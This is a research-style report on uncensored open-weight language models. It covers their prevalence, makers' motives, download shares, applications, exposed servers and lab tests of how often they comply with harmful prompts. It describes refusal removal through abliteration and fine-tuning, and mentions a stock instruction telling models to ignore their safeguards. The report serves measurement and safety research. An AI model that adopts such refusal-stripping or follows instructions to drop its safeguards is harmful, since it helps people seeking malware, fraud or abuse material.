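Most makers work with small models. 10a Labs finds that 41% of entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. In Sokhansanj's data, the most common size is 8.1 billion parameters, with about 1,750 repositories, and smaller clusters appear around 3 billion and 13 billion. The most common storage size is 15.8 gigabytes, about what an 8-billion-parameter model needs at 16 bits per weight. A model this large just fits on a good gaming graphics card, and a 4-bit copy fits on an ordinary laptop.

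The typical uncensored model is far smaller than the best open-weight models, so the number of variants is a poor measure of how many people can run a powerful model without refusals. Hardware limits may partly explain the small size, but makers can also only alter what developers release, and developers have released many models of about that size. A small model is also quicker to alter and takes less compute to test.

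Chinese models were the source of 1% of new uncensored repositories in 10a Labs' data in the first quarter of 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025. Their share has since ranged from 43% to 51%. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 80% of the Chinese total. Western models still lead by 57% to 38% over the whole period, mainly because of Meta's Llama, which makes up about half of the Western entries.

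Sokhansanj finds the same shift with a different method. Qwen's share of uncensored repositories rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards. Google's Gemma also gained, from 4.2% to 11.9%, so the shift was not only towards Chinese models. Microsoft's Phi fell from 3.5% to 1.4%. Sokhansanj thinks Phi's refusals may be harder to remove, but hobbyists may also have been less interested in Phi. The counts are consistent with either explanation.

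10a Labs attributes the rise of Chinese models to availability. Chinese models are not the favourite of most leading makers, which suggests that makers aren't seeking them out for their own sake. The most prolific maker that favours Chinese models takes 61% of its originals from Chinese families, while two other leading accounts take 83% and 69% of theirs from Western ones. Hobbyists of every kind have also been moving to Qwen, which fits the availability explanation. Qwen accounts for about 30% of uncensored models and about 5% of the hub as a whole, but this comparison exaggerates the difference because the hub total includes image generators, speech models and classifiers, for which nobody would choose a Qwen chat model.

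### Motives

Most of what researchers know about motives comes from the few makers who have explained themselves in public. In a blog post called *uncensored models*, one prominent maker argues from ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." The maker says that a program on the owner's machine, like a knife or a car, shouldn't question its owner's purpose. The maker also argues on technical grounds that someone who wants a model with their own rules needs to start from one that follows instructions, unlike a base model, but doesn't already have a company's rules. A publisher of crime novels, for instance, might want a model that will describe a murder but won't give medical advice. This is a reasonable case for having some uncensored models, but it doesn't explain why there should be thousands.

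Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool that automates abliteration, gives a more political reason. He told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable, and that this creates "a stifling intellectual climate". He also fears that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. He thinks criminals will use such models because they use tools of every kind. He told Stokel-Walker that abliteration turns a model into "an answering machine".

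Ordinary hobbyists may care less about censorship than these statements suggest. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) classifies comments on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. Censorship came up 34 times, compared with 94 for openness as a business strategy. In 26 of the 34 cases, commenters said models shouldn't be censored, and in the other eight they said uncensored models give a truer picture of human beings. Some complained that censorship lowers the quality of models. One argued that a model reasons worse if its developer blocks sexual content, because flirting and romance are a normal part of human life. Many commenters only use models, so their views are at best indirect evidence about makers.

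Curiosity is probably also a common motive. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, cites research from 2014 that found intellectual stimulation to be a main motive of hobbyist developers. That research predates all of these models, but its finding would fit the 640 accounts that published only one uncensored model. Those accounts could also belong to people who wanted a single variant for private use and uploaded it because storage on the hub was free. *Position* also mentions that researchers who study such online communities risk harassment and having their private details published, which may be one reason there is so little evidence.

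Makers' own tags and descriptions give a broader but cruder picture. Lin and colleagues searched them for stated purposes and found at least one for nearly all of the 11,598 models they studied, and several for many of them.

| Stated purpose | Models | Share of all models |
|---|---|---|
| Uncensored content in general | 5,056 | 44% |
| Sexual or other adult role-play | 3,446 | 30% |
| Sexual content | 2,411 | 21% |
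| Adult storytelling | 2,369 | 20% |
| Violent content | 832 | 7% |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 | 7% |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 | 4% |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 | 3% |
| Hateful or insulting speech | 238 | 2% |
| Self-harm and mental health | 237 | 2% |

Lin and colleagues call all ten categories "malicious functionalities", which is too strong for medical advice or for a model that merely claims to be uncensored. The table also counts every repackaged copy, so a role-play model with ten copies adds eleven to its row. Even so, adult fiction is a much more common stated purpose than hacking. Makers with criminal intentions have a reason not to state them, but Stokel-Walker found several variants on the hub in November 2026 whose makers advertised them for offensive cyber operations.

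Some uncensored models are also made for money. 10a Labs describes a commercial AI service that commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known maker and sells access to it. The usual repackagers then posted 73 copies of the model on the hub, alongside their copies of hobbyists' models.

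## Download comparisons between uncensored and safety-tuned models

People download safety-tuned models far more often than uncensored variants. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj's census of 8,608 uncensored model repositories, recorded 43,066,092 downloads by September 2025. That is only 12% more than the 38.4 million downloads of a single safety-tuned model, Alibaba's official Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

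Both figures appear to be raw lifetime totals, which software can get by querying the hub, although the hub's model pages show only the past 30 days. A popular official model probably gets more automated traffic than a hobbyist's fine-tune, so the official model's 38.4 million downloads may represent many fewer people than the 43.1 million. But the 38.4 million downloads are for only one official model, while Alibaba has released more than 460 open models, according to Fortune, and other developers also have popular chat models.

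### The 2% estimate

For the uncensored share of the whole hub, the nearest available total is the 2.2 billion downloads that Longpre and colleagues counted up to August 2025:

43.1 million ÷ 2,200 million ≈ 0.02, or about 2%

This figure is rough because the two totals were counted differently. Longpre and colleagues removed repeat downloads by the same user on the same day. Sokhansanj couldn't do this because the hub doesn't publish downloads per user. If removing repeats halved the uncensored total, the share would fall to 1%. Using raw counts for both totals would also lower the share, since 43.1 million is 1.5% of the 2.8 billion raw downloads in Friedman's snapshot, which apparently covers a single month.

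Several omissions, however, lower the count of uncensored downloads. The hub gave no download count for 837 of the repositories. If these averaged about 5,500 downloads each, like the rest, they would add 4.6 million downloads and raise the share to 2.2%. The search also missed uncensored models that use none of its 18 terms and any that were no longer on the hub. The count also excludes downloads from other sites, and Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified had spread to other large platforms. But some of the 43.1 million downloads are of role-play models that may still refuse harmful requests.

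Uncensored models must have more than 2% of chat-model downloads, because text generation had only about a fifth of downloads among popular models in 2025. A fifth of 2.2 billion is 440 million, which would give uncensored models nearly 10% of text-model downloads. That is probably too high, because it still divides a raw count of uncensored downloads by a de-duplicated total. Meta's models alone had 227 million raw downloads in the first seven and a half months of 2026, more than five times the uncensored total up to the previous September. A few percent seems more likely than 10%, but the data are not enough to be sure.

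### A larger total from a broader definition

Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads for each of their 11,598 uncensored models. Multiplying the two gives about 179 million downloads, more than four times Sokhansanj's total, although Lin and colleagues collected their data two months earlier. Dividing this by the hub's 2.2 billion downloads would give uncensored models an 8% share.

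Most of the difference comes from a few very popular models, which the paper lists in a table of the ten most downloaded. They are grouped by maker below.

| Maker | Models in the top ten | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | One base model and two chat models | 42.5 million |
| EleutherAI | Four base models | 30.1 million |
| A team at Hugging Face | A chat model and a coding assistant | 9.4 million |
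| A community group | A role-play fine-tune | 3.0 million |
| Total | Ten | 85.1 million |

These ten models make up less than 0.1% of the list but account for 47% of its downloads. Only one of them, the role-play fine-tune, came from hobbyists. The most downloaded, with 20 million downloads, is Mistral's first 7-billion-parameter base model. It is the uncensored model that the paper describes as having over 19 million installs. Many people download a base model to train something else on it, including models that refuse harmful requests.

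The rest of the list looks much more like Sokhansanj's. Lin and colleagues say that 25 models had more than a million downloads each. The fifteen outside the top ten must have had between 15 million and 38 million in total, because each had more than a million but no more than the tenth model's 2.6 million. The other 11,573 models therefore had between 56 million and 79 million downloads, or roughly 4,800 to 6,800 each on average, a range that includes Sokhansanj's average of about 5,500. A typical uncensored model has fewer downloads than these averages suggest, since even in Lin and colleagues' full list only 8% of models had more than 10,000.

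Lin and colleagues also rank the models by users' likes. Three of the ten most liked are uncensored or role-play models made by the community, compared with one of the ten most downloaded. This fits the idea that uncensored variants get more attention than use. It may also reflect automated traffic, because a server that downloads a base model every night raises its download count without adding likes.

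### Matched pairs from 2024

A fairer test compares an official model with an uncensored variant of the same model, so that both have the same size and nearly the same abilities. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, provide two such pairs, although they were studying abusive language and not popularity. They took six official chat models from Google, Meta and Microsoft and searched the hub for derivatives of each, sorted by monthly downloads. They discarded quantized copies and chose two derivatives per model. Their appendix gives monthly downloads as of 23 September 2024, including these:

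| Official chat model | Monthly downloads | Derivative | Monthly downloads | Official downloads for each derivative download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 627,494 | Uncensored | 1,257 | 499 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 364,325 | Uncensored | 1,187 | 307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,870,859 | Tuned for German | 8,293 | 467 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,870,859 | Tuned for Chinese | 41,263 | 94 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 360,398 | Tuned for Italian | 5,629 | 64 |

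The official Llama 2 model had about 500 times as many downloads as its uncensored variant, and the official Llama 3.1 model was almost as far ahead of its German version. Official models have far more downloads than individual derivatives of any kind, so a wide gap doesn't show that people are avoiding uncensored models in particular. Together, the twelve derivatives in the study had about 64,000 downloads that month, less than 1% of the six official models' 7.8 million. At that monthly rate, the official models would need five and a half months to match the 43.1 million downloads that Sokhansanj recorded for the whole uncensored set.

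Among the twelve derivatives, the four described as Chinese, German, Italian and Japanese versions had 87% of the downloads, and the two uncensored variants had just under 4%. The sample is too small to represent the whole hub. Hawkins and colleagues noticed, however, that the most popular fine-tunes of chat models were often made either to support another language or to uncensor the model. Each uncensored variant still had few downloads compared with an official release.

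The pairs also leave out many ways of getting an uncensored model. Hawkins and colleagues excluded quantized copies, which someone running a model on an ordinary computer would probably have chosen, and there were other uncensored variants of Llama 2. Counting quantized copies wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap, because official models have them too. Matching the official Llama 2 model's downloads would have taken about 500 uncensored files as popular as the one in the table.

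Access rules may slightly reduce the download counts of official models. Some developers require users to log in before downloading a model, but Sokhansanj notes that third-party copies don't always require this. Someone who only wants to avoid logging in may download a third-party copy, whether or not it refuses requests.

### Popular variants in 2026

Some uncensored variants now have far more downloads than those in the 2024 pairs. One abliterated copy of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B had about 216,000 downloads in 2026. An uncensored variant of Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, had 437,000 in a 2026 Hugging Face listing. That is about 370 times the monthly figure for the uncensored Gemma variant of 2024, assuming the listing covers the usual 30 days.

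Calculating a current ratio would require the official model's download count for the same 30 days, but the ratio for Gemma has probably fallen a long way. If the official Gemma 4 E4B were still downloaded 307 times as often as its uncensored variant, it would have had about 134 million downloads in the month. Fortune, citing Hugging Face's figures, reported 418 million downloads for all of Google's models together from January to mid-August 2026, or about 56 million a month. Even if this one model accounted for all 56 million, the ratio would be only 128 to 1, and it is presumably much lower because Google has many other popular models.

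If the 437,000 is a lifetime total instead, the old ratio would mean that this one official model has about a third of the downloads of all Google's models in 2026 so far, which is possible but hard to believe.

These variants are exceptionally popular; two others in the same listing had 61,900 and 5,070 downloads. Hawkins and colleagues also looked for popular derivatives, but only among unquantized versions of six small models, so some of the apparent rise comes from comparing different selections. Automated downloads may account for more of it. Even so, the two popular variants of 2026 together had about 650,000 downloads, or 1.5% of the 43.1 million Sokhansanj recorded for the 8,608 repositories up to September 2025. That figure is almost certainly out of date as a measure of total use. It is less clear whether the uncensored share has risen, since downloads of official models have been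 growing too.

### Derivatives made for safety

Hobbyists could also make models safer than the originals, for example by training a chat model to refuse more kinds of harmful request. Such derivatives seem to be uncommon, though nobody appears to have counted them. One reason may be low demand, since people who want a model that refuses harmful requests can usually download the developer's own chat version, whereas those who don't want refusals have to look elsewhere.

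Safety-tuned models are also harder to find than uncensored ones, because their makers have no common label like "uncensored". Lin and colleagues took their 1,218 safety-trained models from companies and non-profits, which they thought were more likely than individuals to vet a model rigorously. Their method therefore could not show how many hobbyists also safety-train models.

Some hobbyist fine-tunes accidentally make a model slightly safer. Hawkins and colleagues gave each model 1,000 severely toxic prompts. The German version of Llama 3.1 responded to 5.7% of them with abusive text, compared with 7.2% for the official model, and the researchers found the difference statistically credible. The German version was downloaded 8,293 times in the month, more than three times as often as the two uncensored variants combined.

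Those downloads are poor evidence of a preference for safety, though. People presumably chose the model because they wanted better German, and neither its page nor those of the other eleven derivatives gave safety results. The Chinese version was five times as popular as the German one but did worse than the official model on the same prompts, producing abusive text 10.2% of the time.

Safety classifiers, another kind of safety-oriented model, label text as harmful or harmless rather than answering requests. Chatbot operators can use them to block messages, and researchers can use them to measure how often a model produces harmful text. Hawkins and colleagues used one to score the answers in their study. That classifier is the default toxicity measure in Hugging Face's Evaluate library, a set of tools for testing models, so people who run the standard test may download it without choosing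 it.

Download counts are therefore a bad way to compare classifiers with uncensored variants, especially since a website could download a classifier once and use it to check a million messages a day. For chat models, the official safety-tuned version remains the better comparison because most users would otherwise run it.

### Most derivatives have neither purpose

Uncensored models are a tiny fraction of the hub, but their share within each family of language models is more informative. 10a Labs gives the percentage of its 12,360 uncensored repositories that come from each family, and Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, gives the total number of derivatives in each family. Combining these figures gives the following approximate shares.

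| Family | Uncensored repositories to March 2026 | All derivatives, summer 2026 | Uncensored share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen | 3,760 | 151,448 | 2.5% |
| Google's models, mainly Gemma for uncensoring | 1,200 | 82,506 | 1.5% |
| Meta's Llama | 3,660 | 32,200 | 11% |

Chinese models were the source of 38% of the uncensored repositories, and 80% of those, or about 3,760, came from Qwen. Llama's total is calculated from Hugging Face's statement that Qwen has 4.7 times as many derivatives as Llama.

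The shares are approximate because the second count ends several months after the first, which makes every share slightly too low. Google's total also includes derivatives of models that don't hold conversations, so the share for Gemma alone is probably higher than 1.5%. The Llama share, however, may be too high. 10a Labs could identify a model's family from its name or description, while Hugging Face's count of derivatives may depend on the parent that the uploader recorded. Uncensored Llama models with no recorded parent would then appear in the first column of numbers but not in the second.

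Even with these problems, uncensored models probably make up at most a small minority of the derivatives in each of the three families. The rest include quantized copies, versions for particular languages and models tuned for specific tasks. Hugging Face describes small models used for search, tagging and document processing, and somewhat larger ones used for coding and reasoning. A company that tunes a model to sort invoices has no reason to remove its refusals and little reason to add more.

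### Role-play and local chat

The uncensored share varies greatly with the kind of use. It was close to zero among models offered through large online services in 2025. In October of that year, Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter. People who use an official model through such a service don't add to its download count, so downloads understate how much more use safety-tuned models get overall.

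The share is probably higher at home, especially for role-play. Adult role-play and fiction are among the most common purposes stated by makers of uncensored models. Someone who wants a sexual or violent scene has a strong reason to choose an uncensored variant, because the official model may stop mid-story. The same person may be content with the official version for help with a spreadsheet, a difference that a single overall percentage hides.

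Uncensored models can have a small share of all downloads but a substantial share within one group of users. Suppose they account for 3% of all text-model downloads, and people running models at home account for 20%. If nearly all the uncensored downloads are by people at home, uncensored models make up about 15% of home downloads. The share could be higher still among people who mainly want role-play. These figures are only illustrative, since the hub doesn't report who downloads a model for use at home.

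One result in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* seems to count against this. Models labelled as quantized, the kind best suited to home computers, make up 47.5% of the repositories in the analysis but only 10.1% of the downloads. That would suggest most downloads are of larger files, which are less convenient for home users. But the same paper attributes 21.5% of all downloads to a single repackager, whose uncensored uploads are compressed copies, according to 10a Labs. The two figures are hard to reconcile. Sokhansanj inferred quantization from labels and left out a third of the repositories because their labels were missing or unclear, so the 10.1% is probably too low.

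Many home users also get their models outside Hugging Face. Among the applications 10a Labs found that use uncensored models, 43% mention Ollama in their instructions, and only 14% mention a direct download from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's count leaves out downloads from Ollama's own registry. That registry also offers official models, so including its downloads would raise the counts for both uncensored and official models. The uncensored share would probably rise only if Ollama users are more likely than other downloaders to want a model that doesn't refuse.

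## Traces of use in applications, forums and surveys

Nobody can monitor the models people run at home, so researchers have to rely on people who make some of their use public. These include programmers who share code, companies that run chat services, sellers on criminal forums, owners who leave a server open to the internet, and hobbyists who write about their models on Reddit.

### Applications on GitHub

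10a Labs searched GitHub, the largest public site for sharing code, for the names of uncensored models, types of application and topic tags, and found 44,705 candidate repositories. After sorting, 1,643 remained that used an uncensored model, recommended one or had one as the default. General chatbots made up 37%, security tools 16% and document-processing programs 16%. Only 92, or 6%, were for adult role-play or storytelling, although these are among the most common purposes the models' makers state. Role-players may have little reason to write a program, since ready-made chat software will load almost any model.

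10a Labs classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, the other 1,232 (75%) as ambiguous, and none as benign. A program that summarises someone's PDF files counts as ambiguous if its default model is uncensored, because the firm assumes that the programmer deliberately chose a model without refusals. That assumption is doubtful in many cases. One family of uncensored models powers 30% of the applications. 10a Labs says this is mainly because programmers can install it from Ollama's registry with a single command, so some of them probably chose it for convenience.

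The malicious label also covers more than crime. 10a Labs applies it to programs designed for hacking, fraud or malware, and to those whose content specifically exploits the lack of refusals, which could include a generator of sexual stories. The set contains 257 security tools, 9 malware generators and the 92 adult applications. Even if all 358 were labelled malicious, at least 53 other applications with that label must be chatbots, coding tools or something else. Many of the security tools may be legitimate, since companies hire testers to attack their systems with the same kinds of program. As with the firm's count of models, nobody checked the automatic sorting.

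Human reviewers arrived at a much lower figure for a smaller set. Lin and colleagues searched GitHub for the names of the uncensored models they had identified and found 1,045 repositories. Two security professionals spent seven days reviewing them and kept 229 applications. The reviewers agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They judged 14 applications (6%) malicious. Eleven of these were for adult role-play and three for adult storytelling, and none was for hacking or fraud. Most of the 229 were local assistants with benign purposes.

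At the same rate, 10a Labs' set would contain about 100 malicious applications instead of 411. The sets differ, though, because Lin and colleagues finished in mid-2025, before many of 10a Labs' applications existed, and count base models as uncensored. 10a Labs' searches by type of application may also have turned up more hacking tools. The malicious share could really have been higher in the later set, but the 25% figure needs a human check before anyone relies on it.

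Publishing code doesn't show that anyone runs it. The 1,643 repositories have about 11,600 stars, which are bookmarks from other users, and 1,800 forks, which are copies that others made to work on, an average of about seven stars and one fork each. A group of 109 applications accounts for 4,264 of the stars, and the rest average fewer than five. Offensive tools can attract more interest. One user's hacking assistant had 201 stars, and their malware generator had 25.

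An application with no stars may still have many users if its author runs it as a service. 10a Labs found 110 repositories that mention the messaging app Telegram, where a bot can let people use an uncensored model without installing it.

### Web services and criminal forums

A working website is better evidence of use than published code. Lin and colleagues began with 853 web applications that advertised uncensored services in seven directories of AI tools. GPT-4o and human reviewers narrowed these to 188 that seemed to generate uncensored text. The researchers then looked for the names of the underlying models in settings menus, user discussions and network traffic. They identified models for 65 services, 52 of which used at least one uncensored open model. The proportion may be similar or quite different among the other 123.

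| Collection | Size | Leading purposes | Classed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub applications (10a Labs) | 1,643 | General chat (37%), security (16%), document processing (16%) | 25% |
| GitHub applications (Lin and colleagues) | 229 | Uncensored chat, with smaller numbers for role-play and storytelling | 6% |
| Web services (Lin and colleagues) | 52 | Adult role-play (71%), uncensored chat (29%), hacking and malicious code (19%), adult storytelling (15%) | 83% |
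| Forum listings (Lin and colleagues) | 32 | Adult role-play, malicious code, hacking | No figure |

(A web service can have more than one purpose.)

The 83% is so high because Lin and colleagues count all adult role-play and storytelling as malicious. Only ten of the 52 services offered help with hacking or malicious code. Some of the role-play is plainly harmful, since 29 of the 37 role-play services had characters that users could steer into scenarios of child sexual abuse, but the same label covers sexual fiction about adults. Role-play is also the most common category partly because two of the seven directories searched list only adult chatbots.

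Visitors to these sites may be using other kinds of models, since about 71% of the services also offered models with safeguards or closed models such as GPT-4o. Some visitors may use an uncensored model without knowing it. The operators of one erotic role-play service had renamed two community models in the menu, hiding their origin. That service had more than 14,000 active users, according to its page on the chat platform Discord. Lin and colleagues found 183 accounts there that reported paying $19.99 to $99.99 a month for membership, and they treat that count as a minimum.

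The same researchers found little on criminal forums. They collected 16,106 listings from three forums by searching for the names of uncensored models, but only 32 had anything to do with language models. Twenty advertised applications, and in the other twelve, experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for a commercial criminal chatbot. Together, the 32 listings mentioned 61 models. Some sellers claimed to use an old base model from EleutherAI, which did not need to be uncensored.

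The small number may understate how often criminals use such models, because the search would miss any advertisement that doesn't name its model, and a seller who charges for access has a good reason not to name one that customers could download for free. But sellers may also use other kinds of model. *Malla* (2024), an earlier study of criminal services by three of the same researchers, identified eight underlying models and classed four as uncensored. Two of those four were older OpenAI models, which customers reached through the company's servers.

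### Hosted access and role-play

Hosted access removes the need for a good graphics card or any technical skill. In October 2025, OpenRouter had only one uncensored model, the one reported in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, but the 52 websites show that smaller services already offered such models.

By 2026 the commercial service that had commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known maker was openly selling such models alongside mainstream ones. According to 10a Labs, the service offers 144 models for text, images, video and audio, including versions of Claude and Gemini. Its uncensored chat model costs $0.20 per million input tokens (roughly 750,000 English words), and its uncensored role-play model costs $0.50. On GitHub, 77 repositories connect to the service or use the uncensored model it commissioned. Nobody appears to have repeated the OpenRouter count, so it is unclear whether the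 large general services have changed too.

OpenRouter's own records suggest that people do a lot of role-play without uncensored models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic on the service. Open models handled about a third of the tokens by late 2025. Role-play made up about 52% of open-model use, and programming another 15% to 20%. The ten open-model makers with the most traffic were all companies, led by DeepSeek. OpenRouter offered so few uncensored models that most of the open-model role-play almost certainly ran on models no hobbyist had altered. Closed models handled 42% of all role-play in the study's last weeks.

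Demand for role-play is a poor measure of demand for uncensored variants, because many role-players may never ask for anything that an official model refuses. In Aubakirova and colleagues' data, about 60% of role-play tokens fell under role-playing games, 15.6% under resources for writers and 15.4% under adult content.

The adult share is probably too low. Google's text classifier assigned the categories using only the first 1,000 characters of each prompt, so it could miss a story that turned sexual later. OpenRouter also classified only about 0.25% of prompts, all from users who had agreed to share data in return for a discount, and people with embarrassing requests may have been less willing to agree. The percentages are also shares of tokens rather than of users. A long story uses many tokens because the model reprocesses the earlier conversation for each reply, so a few devoted role-players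 can use more tokens than a large number of people asking short questions.

### Exposed servers

Internet scans come closer to measuring home use. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but some owners open it to the internet, deliberately or by mistake. Because it has no built-in password, anyone can then list the models installed on it. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this on 362 days between February 2025 and February 2026 and found exposed servers at 152,137 addresses in total, with about 13,250 on an average day.

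The ten most common models were all mainstream releases, including versions of Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek-R1, and made up about a third of the entries on the servers' lists. Xu and colleagues recorded some 26,000 other model names but didn't sort them into censored and uncensored. The tenth most common model appeared in about 6% of the daily observations, so no uncensored variant can have appeared under a single name more often than that. Hundreds of rarer variants could still add up to a substantial share.

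SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* (2026), a joint project with the scanning company Censys, also looked for signs of intent. It covered 175,108 Ollama servers over 293 days. At least 201 of them (0.1%) had a standard "uncensored" instruction that told the model to ignore its safeguards. The true number may be higher, because the researchers could see only some of the servers' instructions. The figure also doesn't measure how many servers ran uncensored variants. A model without refusals needs no such instruction, so the servers that had one may well have been running official models.

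SentinelLABS also ranks models by family, with Llama first, Qwen2 second and Gemma2 third. Uncensored Llama variants also belong to the Llama family, so the ranking doesn't show how many servers run the original models.

The number of these servers in people's homes is uncertain. In Xu and colleagues' data, 57% of the addresses with a host name belonged to cloud and hosting companies and 15% to residential connections, but more than half of all addresses had no host name. SentinelLABS puts 56% of servers on telecom networks, which include home internet providers, under one classification and 32% under another. Many of the servers may be idle or closed to requests. In *Ollama Drama*, Censys sent test questions to 10,600 of them, and about 1,500 answered.

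The security company UpGuard (2025) collected prompts leaked by servers running llama.cpp, which are rarer and more direct evidence of use than a list of the models a server has installed. *Security Flaw in AI Chatbots Exposes Explicit User Fantasies* (Kost, 2025) reports that 117 of about 400 exposed systems were leaking prompts. UpGuard collected around 1,000 prompts in 24 hours, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Only three systems ran role-play, two of them overtly sexual, but UpGuard's researcher described the prompts as basically all sexually explicit role-play, some of it involving children.

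If that description is right, fewer than 3% of the leaking servers produced nearly all the requests. Role-play therefore looks like almost the only use when measured by requests, but a minor one when measured by servers. UpGuard couldn't identify the websites or services involved, and sexual content doesn't prove that a model was an uncensored variant. The sample may also be unusual. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) counted 4,234 exposed llama.cpp servers in April 2025, about ten times as many as UpGuard examined, though it used a different search method.

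### What home users say

There seems to be no published survey of a representative sample of home users. The nearest substitute is *Open AI in the Wild*, the study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA. Its researchers started with 52,518 posts from March 2023 to January 2025, grouped them by topic, and favoured those with the most comments. They analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments, and one researcher did all the coding. Threads that attract many comments may be more contentious than ordinary ones, and people who post on such a forum are probably keener than most users.

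Forum members gave several reasons for running models at home. One used a model in therapy and needed to keep patients' information private. Others had seen updates to a commercial service break their programs and wanted a model that wouldn't change without warning. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest online provider. These reasons apply equally to safety-tuned models, so running a model at home isn't evidence that someone wants to remove its refusals.

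Members who wanted uncensored models mentioned horror stories and erotic role-play, which some defended as a safer alternative to conventional pornography. Members had little reason to mention criminal uses on a public forum, so the absence of such uses from the study is weak evidence that they are rare.

Many members also found local models hard to install, and one called the process "a usability nightmare". Hosted services may therefore reach different, less technical people, few of whom would be on a forum about local models.

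### Private use

| Evidence | Main omissions |
|---|---|
| GitHub applications | Private code, other code-sharing sites, people who use ready-made programs, and results beyond the first 1,000 for each search |
| Web services | Services outside the seven directories, and those whose models the researchers couldn't identify |
| Forum listings | Private channels, and sellers who don't name their model |
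| OpenRouter | Models that people run themselves, especially small ones |
| Server scans | Computers behind home routers and firewalls, and, in Xu and colleagues' scan, servers that don't use Ollama's default port (over a quarter, according to Censys) |
| Reddit comments | People who read without posting, and people who never visit |

The simplest way to use an uncensored variant, and possibly the most common, is to download it and chat with it in a desktop program. Someone who does this appears in none of these records and, at most, adds one to a download count.

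The uses that people keep private probably differ from those they publish. Someone who writes sexual fiction for their own enjoyment has no reason to put code on GitHub, and neither does a scammer who writes fraudulent emails and needs no partners or customers. Both uses could be common without changing the percentages above. The UpGuard leak gives the most direct view of what people ask when they think nobody is watching, but it covers a single day and may come mostly from the customers of two or three websites.

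## Laboratory tests of modified models

Two of the studies that counted uncensored models also tested some of them. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj gave 50 harmful prompts to 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Lin and colleagues gave 55 prompts to 106 models. The uncensored models answered 69.3% of them, and the models with safeguards answered 23.1%.

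### How the tests compare

| | Sokhansanj | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Uncensored models | 20 | 84 |
| Models with safeguards | 5 | 22 |
| Choice of models | The top candidate in each family, favouring large and recent models | 12 at random for each of four ways of making one, plus the models they came from |
| Prompts | 50, drafted by an AI model and edited by hand | 55, five from each of 11 categories in a published set |
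| Grading | GPT-5 read each answer | A program searched each answer for 227 refusal phrases |
| Meaning of compliance | A full or partial answer | Any answer without a refusal phrase |

Sokhansanj's rule for choosing models favoured large ones, whereas the typical uncensored model has about 8 billion parameters. This probably matters little, because compliance did not vary systematically with size, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion. A bigger weakness is that the study included only five unmodified models. One of them, DeepSeek's own derivative of a Qwen model, complied with 39% of the prompts, while the other four averaged about 14%. A different choice of five could easily have moved the baseline by several points, but could hardly have closed the 61-point gap between modified and unmodified models.

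Of the 84 uncensored models in Lin and colleagues' study, 48 were drawn at random and the other 36 are their parents, which can include developers' own base models. If a base model continues a harmful question with more questions, a search for refusal phrases counts the output as compliance.

Phrase searches can also mistake compliance for refusal. If a character in a story says "I'm sorry, but I can't", the program may record a refusal even though the model wrote the whole scene. This could partly explain why adult content had the lowest compliance rate of the 11 categories, although adult role-play is one of the most common purposes that makers state. Seven of the categories appear below.

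| Category of prompt | Uncensored models | Models with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 89% | 30% |
| Political campaigning | 81% | 22% |
| Fraud and deception | 79% | 25% |
| Child abuse | 66% | 21% |
| Hate, insults and violence | 53% | 19% |
| Personal financial advice | 53% | 23% |
| Adult content | 40% | 15% |

A grader that reads the whole answer should do better, but this depends heavily on the grader. Of the five that Sokhansanj tried, GPT-5 almost always agreed with his own judgement about compliance, but Llama 3.3 70B agreed only 68.3% of the time. Lin and colleagues used the same Llama model and GPT-4o for a second measure, scoring the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The two graders gave uncensored models similar average scores, 4.18 and 4.24, but they may still have disagreed about individual answers.

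Some of the prompts, such as requests for a campaign leaflet or a pension fund recommendation, are also much less dangerous than others. Sokhansanj wrote some prompts to test whether models follow Chinese rules on social stability and the labelling of deepfakes, and unmodified models often answered these too. Modification made a much larger difference for harmful instructions, a category that includes phishing scripts, where compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%.

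In both studies, the uncensored models still refused a fair number of requests. The exact percentages depend on the prompts and the grader, so the 11-point difference between the two averages is probably weak evidence that the models differ.

### What a compliance rate leaves out

In Lin and colleagues' test, uncensored models answered 89% of the malware prompts, but a model can comply with a request and still give a useless answer. The harmfulness scores are another language model's ratings of how dangerous the answers appear, and they don't show whether the code runs. The compliance rates also don't show how the answers compare with what the same person could have found in ten minutes with a search engine.

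The rate at which a modified model complies with harmful requests is fairly informative about abuse and simple fraud, but much less so about weapons or advanced hacking. An insulting message or a phishing email is finished once the model has written it, and anyone can judge its quality by reading it. But a chemical procedure with one wrong step may fail completely, and a user who needed the model's help is unlikely to spot the mistake.

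The additional help that a variant gives, per 100 harmful requests, is roughly

extra help = (Cᵥ − Cₒ) × q × n

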